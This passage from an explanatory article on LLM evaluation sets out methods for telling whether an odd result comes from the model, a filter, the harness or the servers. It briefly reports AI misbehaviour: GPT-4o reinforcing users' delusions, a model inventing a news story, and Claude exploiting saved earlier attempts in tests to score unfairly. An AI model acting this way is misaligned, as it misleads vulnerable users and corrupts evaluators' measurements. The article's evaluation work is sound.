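To test whether hidden instructions explained the difference, Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated system prompts to their API requests for five of the models. Agreement between repeated answers fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the websites' 94.8%. But the typical accuracy gap on a benchmark, regardless of whether the API or the website scored higher, barely changed, going from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the sampling settings had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one case.

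System prompts may therefore explain why the websites were less consistent, but probably not why they were less accurate. However, the circulated prompts could have been incomplete or out of date. The researchers also could not confirm that both routes used the same version of each model, so some of the gap may come from differences between the models themselves.

Websites often have extra safeguards, but their answers are not always more restrained. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models by both routes and found more hostility in the answers from the websites.

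### Sensitive conversations

Longer conversations give the product layer more chances to intervene. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) used the model Kimi K2 to play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They ran 14 scenarios of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the API and the ChatGPT interface. OpenAI offered the two API endpoints specifically for evaluating how the models behave in ChatGPT.

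GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, through the API as on the website. It referred the user to outside help 40 times as often on the website. GPT-5, by contrast, behaved slightly worse on the website than through the API.

Kirgis and colleagues note that ChatGPT can move sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, and that nobody can test this at scale through the API. Some of the website's "GPT-4o" answers may therefore have come from another model. Rerouting would not easily explain the GPT-5 result unless the reasoning model handled these conversations worse. With only 14 conversations per condition, the smaller difference could also be due to chance.

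The API results also changed over time. In an August 2025 test with the same scenarios, GPT-5's endpoint produced about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same, so a change in the harness or grader is an unlikely explanation. The GPT-5 endpoint was called `gpt-5-chat-latest`, which does not specify a fixed version.

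### Telling a filter from a refusal

An API may report a block in a field such as `stop_reason` or as an error, but an evaluator using a website usually has to rely on other signs, all of which can mislead.

| Sign | Why it suggests a filter | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The wording is always the same | Text that a model samples usually varies | A system prompt that gives the model a set reply |
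| The reply arrives faster than the model can write | The filter stopped the prompt before the model ran | An overload error or a stored answer |
| Text appears and then vanishes | A model cannot take back tokens it has already sent | A lost connection, or a page that restarted the answer |

An unusually fast reply can help identify an input filter, but not an output filter. An output filter can act only after the model has written something, so its blocks may take as long as an ordinary answer. An evaluator can judge whether a reply is unusually fast by comparing its response time with that of a control prompt in the same session.

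Romano and colleagues had better evidence than wording alone because they examined the code of Copilot's web page. Normal answers appeared in an element called "ac-textBlock", while blocked ones appeared in an element called "meta-disclaimer" and always had the same text. A model normally has no control over which element the page uses. An automated test that reads only "ac-textBlock" would record a blocked answer as empty.

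Repeating the prompt gives further evidence of whether a filter or the model blocked it. A model that refuses 27% of the time will almost never refuse twenty times in a row, so twenty straight refusals would suggest a filter. But a model that refuses 99% of the time has an 82% chance of refusing all twenty times. Mixed results do not rule out a filter, since a provider may have turned it on for only some of its servers.

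### Comparing route and topic

A comparison of two routes and two topics can narrow down the cause. The evaluator sends election questions and similar questions on another subject, such as how to renew a passport, to both the website and the API. If $r$ is the share of questions that get no answer, the result to look at is

$$I=(r_{\text{web, election}}-r_{\text{web, other}})-(r_{\text{API, election}}-r_{\text{API, other}})$$

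This measures how much more the topic matters on the website than on the API. The table gives three illustrative cases.

| Case | Website, election | Website, other | API, election | API, other | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 8% | 6% | 4% | 80 points |
| B | 60% | 5% | 58% | 4% | 1 point |
| C | 30% | 27% | 5% | 3% | 1 point |

In case A, something on the website reacts to the topic of elections. In case B, the topic has the same effect on both routes, so the cause is probably the model or a filter that both routes share. In case C, the website fails on every subject, which suggests an overload, a used-up quota or a fault in the program that reads the page.

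With 200 questions in each cell, the standard error of $I$ in case A is about 3.6 points, so chance could not explain a result of 80. In cases B and C, $I$ is close to zero, and only the individual percentages distinguish them.

Neither election audit tested both election questions and control questions on both the website and the API. Romano and colleagues tested election questions on Gemini's website and API but had no other topic for comparison. States United compared election questions with other subjects on Google's website, but only through spot checks, and did not test an API. Adding a few hundred control questions would have been little extra work for either team compared with what they had already done.

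Case A could result from an election filter on the website, a system prompt that tells the model to avoid elections, or a rule that sends election questions to a more cautious model. Refusals with identical wording in a separate page element would suggest a filter, while varied refusals would fit the other two causes better. The evaluator should collect data for all four cells on the same days, because a filter can change a lot within three months, as Copilot's did.

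## What the cases share and how to attribute an anomaly

Comparing a chatbot's website with its API can expose a filter without the provider's help. Engineers found other faults only when they inspected their own servers. The table compares the seven cases.

| Case | Target | Layer responsible | Loud or silent | First symptom | What settled the cause | Could an outsider have seen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
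| Failed calls logged as refusals and zero orders | Weights | Provider's limits and the harness | Loud, until the harness relabelled the errors | A 42% "refusal rate" | Error records in the saved logs | Yes |
| One prompt, 80 answers | Weights | Inference server | Silent | Different texts at temperature zero | Identical texts with batch-invariant software | Yes, with open weights |
| Three Claude faults in 2025 | Endpoint | Routing, server configuration, compiler | Silent | Scattered complaints | Inspection of Anthropic's own servers | No |
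| Complaints about Codex and Claude Code | Product | Mainly the product layer for Claude Code | Silent | Forgetfulness, weaker code | Debugging and prompt tests for Claude Code, nothing conclusive for Codex | In part |
| Coding benchmark under six resource limits | Weights | Test machines | Loud | Scores that did not match the leaderboard | Reruns that changed only the resources | Yes |
| Llama endpoints compared with Meta's weights | Endpoint | Unknown | Silent | Answers unlike the reference copy's | Nothing | Only the difference, not its cause |
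| Election filters on chatbots | Product | Filter | Neither, because the filter worked as designed | Block rates that varied by language | Fixed text in a separate part of the web page | Yes |

### Patterns and exceptions

In most of these cases, the symptom looked like a trait of the model, which seemed to refuse, forget or write worse code. The coding benchmark is the clearest exception, because the crashed containers appeared in the error counts from the start.

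Outsiders could identify the cause when the responsible layer ran on their own machines or left evidence in the response. Fitch, an outside developer, found a Codex fault that OpenAI's investigation had missed, in a program that ran on users' computers. Even full access did not guarantee an answer. Anthropic never reproduced the compiler fault on Sonnet 4, and Tibo reported no main cause for the complaints about Codex.

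Benchmark scores led evaluators to suspect a problem, but they could identify the cause only when two runs differed in just one way. Anthropic could attribute the difference in scores to the resource limits because it had kept the model, harness and tasks the same.

Anomalies often had several causes at once. Three faults overlapped in Claude in 2025, and three changes overlapped in Claude Code in 2026. Amar found that failed calls explained only some of the odd games. So an evaluator who has found one fault still has to check whether it explains the whole anomaly.

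The share of faults that are silent is uncertain. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, classed 75% of failures as silent, but that figure covers all wrong answers, including the models' own mistakes. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) found that 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents were silent. Those incidents all eventually became public, so the sample leaves out any fault that nobody ever noticed.

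### Fix the target and save the full record

Before testing, the evaluator should write down the target of evaluation, the provider, the settings and the model's exact version name. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether a filter's refusal was noise or a finding. Even an exact version name may not identify a single fixed version. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026), a study of models that exchange estimates, reached its models through aliases, which are names that a provider can point at a new version. The study notes that nobody can verify that the versions behind them stayed identical.

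The harness should save every exchange in full, with its status code, times and request identifier, before it interprets any of them. A good example is the second study in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), whose harness wrote each complete exchange to disk before parsing the response. The researchers had begun collecting data without this record, so they set those responses aside and resent the requests. Saving full exchanges from the start avoids this repetition and needs little storage, since 10,000 exchanges of 10 kilobytes each take up 100 megabytes.

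Saved text also lets an evaluator correct a grading mistake without new API calls. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes a script that extracted answers to multiple-choice questions by searching for a single capital letter. When a response began "I can determine that", the script extracted the pronoun "I" as the answer. This bug caused errors of 32 to 41 percentage points, and the researchers found it only when they compared raw outputs.

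The response text alone is not enough to attribute an anomaly. When *MAESTRO* gave three judge models only the final response and the correct answer, they struggled to recognise exceptions and timeouts. Status codes and timings can supply the missing evidence, but someone has to read the records, which takes the most effort. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends reading transcripts from many runs before trusting a score. It adds that when a leading model scores 0% over many attempts, the task is usually broken.

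### Write the error rule before grading

An evaluator who classifies errors after seeing the scores can unintentionally choose the classification that gives the expected result. *Mizan* (2026), a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic, applies the same rule to every model. It retries temporary failures, counts recurring refusals as failures, and reports those refusals separately.

Some events do not fit this rule neatly. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), OpenAI rejected four requests to GPT-6 Luna with a 400 error and a code for a suspected breach of its usage policy. The researchers resent each request once and got four valid answers. Under *Mizan*'s rule, these rejections would count as temporary failures, although a filter caused them. The researchers later decided to record any further such rejection as a refusal without resending the request. Either choice is defensible, but changing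 the rule partway through means that identical events can be counted differently.

*Mizan* also retries empty answers with a higher token limit. With Claude, the harness should check the `stop_reason` field before retrying, because an empty answer may be a classifier refusal.

A strict rule can discard a lot of data. To study why agents failed on Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues kept only runs that ended in a pass, a wrong answer or a timeout, which removed about 27% of all runs. If an agent passed 60% of the remaining runs after such a cut, its pass rate over all runs could be from 44% to 71%. Timeouts also need care, since 11.8% of the timed-out runs had already solved the task.

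*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of basic reliability, shows one way to handle ambiguous failures. It lists wrong answers, refusals, exhausted output limits and harness errors separately for each model, then recalculates the score as if everything except the wrong answers had been correct. This raises Claude Opus 5.5 from 63.0% to 67.4%, still below Claude Sonnet 5.5's uncorrected score of 67.6%, so refusals and cut-off answers cannot explain why Opus ranked lower.

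### Mix control prompts among the test items

When a control prompt fails, the content of the test is an unlikely cause. The harness should scatter controls among the test items, because a block of controls at the end would miss a ten-minute fault earlier in the run. If a fault affects 8% of calls independently, 36 controls give a 95% chance of catching it. For a test of 300 items, that means 12% more requests, most of them short.

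Controls should resemble the test items in length and route, since short prompts can miss long-context faults. Each control also needs its own baseline, because harmless text can trigger a filter. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an outside audit of Claude, sent prompts containing forty digits. Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of the requests when the digits were close together, but 44% ended in a refusal labelled "cyber" when the same digits were separated by spaces.

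Some controls check that a setting takes effect. Raising the reasoning level should normally change a model's score, but Epoch AI found that gpt-oss 120B performed the same at all three levels on Amazon Bedrock. The setting had not been passed correctly from OpenRouter to Bedrock. An evaluator who had tested only one level would have had no reason to suspect this.

Repeating an old measurement is another useful control. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) remeasured a rate that had been 24% in an earlier run and got 1.1%. Regrading the old outputs gave 24.1%, which ruled out the grading software as the cause. The researchers then found that the harness had switched off the model's reasoning by default, so four graphics processors had run for four hours generating answers without reasoning. The run had not crashed, and its numbers all looked plausible.

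### Shuffle the order and spread the runs

Infrastructure errors tend to come in bursts. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of what leads models to misbehave, about 6% of samples failed, and for short periods every new run failed. If an evaluator tests two models one after the other, a burst may affect only one of them, whereas mixing their runs in random order spreads the errors over both. Shuffling takes almost no effort, except where a later test item depends on an earlier one.

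Spreading runs over several days and accounts makes it less likely that one bad session or one faulty server will decide the result. Anthropic also recommends testing at different times and on different days in its report on infrastructure noise. It notes that a provider can reserve hardware for its own evaluations, which outsiders cannot easily do.

This takes time and extra accounts, and it increases the risk that the provider will change the model before the test ends. A cheap daily change-detection test, such as the one-token method of Chauvin and colleagues, can show whether the model has changed. Evaluators should also record which account and route each request used, or they won't be able to tell whether the odd answers came from a single account or route.

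### Change one layer at a time

When an anomaly appears, the evaluator should change one layer at a time, starting with the easiest to check, keep everything else the same, and see whether the anomaly persists.

| Change | Layer to suspect if the anomaly disappears | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the saved responses with the earlier grader | Grader | Almost none |
| Resend the exact requests with a minimal script | Harness | A few API calls |
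| Call the provider directly | Gateway | Another account |
| Repeat the test at a quiet hour | Server load | Waiting |
| Use another provider of the same model | Something specific to the first endpoint | Another account and a full set of calls |
| Run open weights on a rented machine | Something on the provider's side | Hardware and expertise |

Each comparison needs enough requests to rule out sampling variation. A change that seems simple may also alter two layers, as when a new provider requires a different request format. Epoch AI cites the AI company MiniMax, which reported that scores on an agent test differed by 23 percentage points between its own API format and the common one that OpenAI introduced.

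Replacement runs can also introduce unplanned changes. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* replaced four failed trials, running the new ones one after another instead of in batches and raising the time limit for two of them from 60 to 180 seconds. All four new trials worked, but nobody can tell which change helped the two that had both.

Comparing the API with a private copy of the model gives the most control. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test of whether an API behaves like a genuine copy on the evaluator's own machine. In trials on quantized, harmfully retrained and substituted models, the test detected differences more reliably than earlier methods with the same limited number of queries. The method requires open weights, and a mistake in setting up the private copy could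 itself cause a difference.

### Set the number of reruns and report what remains

The evaluator should choose the number of reruns before starting them. Someone who stops as soon as the anomaly disappears will tend to conclude that it was noise, but a fault that affects 5% of runs will not appear in three reruns 86% of the time. Because reruns cost money, Epoch AI ran each of its provider comparisons only four times, although 8 to 32 runs are usual for GPQA Diamond. The evaluator should keep the original result in the record alongside the reruns.

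Some events will remain unexplained. If 20 refusals are unusual and the saved records show that 16 were overload errors, the report should list the other four as unexplained and give the score with and without them, so that readers can judge how much the result depends on them. Terminal-Bench does something similar for version 4.0, describing the remaining errors as mostly refusals and answers that exceeded the output limit.

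### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Suppose an evaluator sends 50 sensitive prompts to an endpoint every afternoon, and the model normally refuses one of them (2%). One afternoon the log shows five refusals (10%). The cause could be a changed model, a new filter, overload errors that the harness mislabelled as refusals, or chance. At a steady refusal rate of 2%, five or more refusals would occur by chance on about one afternoon in 300, or roughly once a year, so chance remains a serious candidate.

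Bayes' rule updates the probability of each cause $c$ after an observation $e$:

$$P(c\mid e)=\frac{P(c)\,P(e\mid c)}{\sum_k P(k)\,P(e\mid k)}$$

$P(c)$ is the prior, the probability of cause $c$ before the observation. $P(e\mid c)$ is the likelihood, the probability of observation $e$ if $c$ is the cause. The sum covers all four causes and makes the resulting probabilities add up to 100%.

The evaluator mixed 50 harmless control prompts into the same session, and several of these also appear as refusals. The evaluator then uses the same harness to send all the prompts to a second provider of the same model and gets normal results. The priors and likelihoods below are illustrative judgements made after the jump in refusals.

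| Cause | Prior | Likelihood that controls fail too | Probability after the controls | Likelihood that the second endpoint is normal | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed model | 20% | 5% | 3.2% | 50% | 1.9% |
| New filter | 30% | 10% | 9.6% | 60% | 6.7% |
| Mislabelled overload errors | 30% | 90% | 86.5% | 90% | 90.7% |
| Chance | 20% | 1% | 0.6% | 95% | 0.7% |

For overload errors, the prior times the likelihood is 0.30 × 0.90, or 0.27. The four products add up to 0.312, so the posterior probability of overload errors is 0.27 / 0.312, or 86.5%. If every control had passed, the same calculation would have lowered that probability to about 4%, and a filter would have been the most likely explanation, at 39%.

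The normal result from the second endpoint does much less to distinguish the four causes, because it is compatible with all of them. It is more useful as evidence against a harness fault that affects every request, which is not in the table, because both endpoints used the same harness. An evaluator with time for only one check should run the controls.

The answer depends on the likelihoods. An evaluator might put the likelihood that a new filter would also block harmless controls at 50% instead of 10%, because spaced digits can trigger a filter. The final probability of overload errors then falls to 71% and that of a filter rises to 26%. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that, for any given cause, the result on the controls does not affect the chance of a normal result at the second endpoint.

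If the evaluator saved the raw responses, reading the five "refusals" is better than calculating probabilities. A 529 code in each would show that they were infrastructure errors, as the overload messages did for Erdem. The calculation is most useful when such records are missing or ambiguous, or when the evaluator must choose which check to run next.

### Users meet the whole system

One objection to this procedure is that the separation is artificial, because a customer who gets a refusal doesn't care whether it came from the weights or a filter. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations makes the related point that a test of an agent measures the model and its harness together. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can simulate an environment's responses to an agent, counts refusals as failures because a simulator that refuses is useless.

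The objection is right when the target is the product, and the procedure allows for this by fixing the target first. It does not apply to faults in the evaluator's own grader or test machines, which customers never encounter. Claude Opus 4.5's first score on CORE-Bench, for example, did not reflect what any user would have experienced. According to Anthropic's guide, the score rose from 42% to 95% after researchers corrected faulty grading and unclear tasks and gave the agent a less restrictive harness. The grader had rejected "96.12", for instance, because the reference answer was "96.124991…".

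Even in an evaluation of a product, the cause of an anomaly affects what the result predicts. A refusal caused by overload may disappear overnight, while one that comes from the weights will probably recur wherever someone deploys the model.

### Infrastructure as an excuse

A more serious objection is that evaluators can blame infrastructure for real misbehaviour. This danger is greatest in safety tests of rare events. If an agent takes a dangerous action in 3 of 1,000 runs, relabelling those three runs as errors means the test reports no dangerous actions.

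Excluding failed runs can have the same effect without any bad intention. *Propensity Inference* warns that this could happen if the model's own action crashed the test environment, or if long runs failed more often and also contained more misbehaviour. The researchers scanned the error messages and traced over 95% of the failures to problems with outside infrastructure, such as errors fetching an API key. Because these failures also came in bursts, the researchers expected most to have occurred before the model produced any output.

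That is good evidence for an average rate but weaker evidence for rare events. If 6% of samples fail and up to 5% of those failures have another cause, as many as 0.3% of all samples remain in doubt, which equals the rate of dangerous runs (3 in 1,000).

A safety evaluator should count an event as infrastructure noise only if the event's own record shows an infrastructure fault, for example an error code and no model output. Events with unclear records should stay in the count as possible misbehaviour. A colleague who has not seen the outcome can apply this rule, which takes some staff time but prevents the outcome from influencing the label.

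An infrastructure fault also does not excuse what a model does in response. In the case Wu described, a logging bug fed error text to a model, but the model still invented the news story. The report should include both the fault and the behaviour.

Good results need the same scrutiny as bad ones, because faults can also make a model look better than it is. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the saved history of earlier attempts, which the harness had not cleared. Evaluators have less incentive to look for a fault when the score is high or the model appears safe.

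### Causes that look identical from outside

Some causes produce the same output, and no outside test can separate them. A filter and a system prompt could both make a chatbot return one fixed sentence, for example, with the same status code and after the same delay. For two causes $A$ and $B$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A\mid e)}{P(B\mid e)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(e\mid A)}{P(e\mid B)}$$

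If every possible observation is equally likely under both causes, the last fraction is always 1, and running more prompts won't help the evaluator tell the causes apart.

This objection is correct, but it covers fewer cases than it may seem. Bajaj distinguishes structural blindness, where no available signal can reveal a failure, from incidental blindness, where a suitable check exists but nobody has put it in place. The blindness was incidental in most of Bajaj's cases involving drifting models, faulty integration or faulty evaluation. It was also incidental in Erdem's case, since the overload messages were in the logs all along.

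Evaluators also do not always need to separate such causes. When they are measuring how often a product refuses, a filter and a system prompt with identical effects give the same result. When they are studying the weights, they should report the cause as unknown. Structural blindness depends on which signals are available, so a provider can remove it by adding one field to its responses.

### What providers could disclose

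Four kinds of information would settle many of these questions.

| Disclosure | Question it would answer | What providers offered in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | Has the model changed? | Fixed version names for some API models, aliases for others |
| Routing identifier | Did the odd answers come from the same servers? | Request IDs that the provider's staff can look up |
| Change log | What else changed that day? | Partial logs, release notes and reports after major incidents |
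| Filter flag | Did a filter or the model refuse? | Labels or error codes on several major APIs |

Filter flags were the most useful of these by late 2026. *GlobeBench* recorded 3,696 refusals, all from four Claude models, and each carried Anthropic's refusal label and a stated reason. The reason was a restriction on cyber content in 99.4% of cases. Because the refusals were labelled, the benchmark could also calculate scores without them. On that basis, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.93% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 36.62%.

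A flag may still not identify which filter acted. *Watermark Claims Under Test* could not establish whether Anthropic's classifier had reacted to the prompt or to the answer. The effect of the spaces suggested that it had reacted to the prompt, but the audit calls this "indicated, not proved". A field identifying which filter acted, input or output, would have answered the question.

Version information is weaker on consumer websites. According to *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (2026), a personal blog post, ChatGPT did not notify subscribers or change the model's name on screen when it moved them to a mini model after they used up their GPT-5.5 messages. OpenAI documented the switch on a help page, but an evaluator cannot use that page to identify which answers were affected. Claude Code users had a similar complaint. InfoQ reports that the program passed some tasks to the smaller Haiku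 model, which users could see only in a detailed log.

Change logs also have gaps. Together AI's log confirmed one model swap that Chauvin and colleagues had detected. After the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic opened an X account to explain product decisions and promised gradual rollouts and broader tests of every system prompt change. It did not promise to publish each prompt change, although one commenter quoted by InfoQ had asked for at least a notice.

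Status pages are too coarse to replace such logs. OpenAI's *Increased latency for Codex compaction for a subset of users* (2026) gives the affected products and the time of recovery, but not which users had the problem. According to the page, its availability figures also combine all customer tiers, models and error types, so an individual customer's experience may differ.

Routing identifiers would fill the largest gap. OpenAI's engineers can trace a reported Codex conversation to the hardware that ran it, but outsiders cannot group their results by hardware. Providers could label each response with an arbitrary code for the group of servers that produced it, without revealing where those servers are or how many there are.

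In the earlier example, 16% of requests were misrouted to servers where accuracy was 70% instead of 80%. With codes that distinguish these servers from the others, an evaluator would need about 1,200 independent requests for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, rather than about 9,800 in each of two periods.

Providers have reasons to withhold some of this information. Detailed filter labels could help people evade the filters, and routing data could reveal commercial information. A provider could give the sensitive details only to approved evaluators, but outsiders would then have to trust those evaluators' conclusions. Version names and dated notices of prompt changes are less risky to share, and they alone would let an evaluator check whether an anomaly began on the day of a change.
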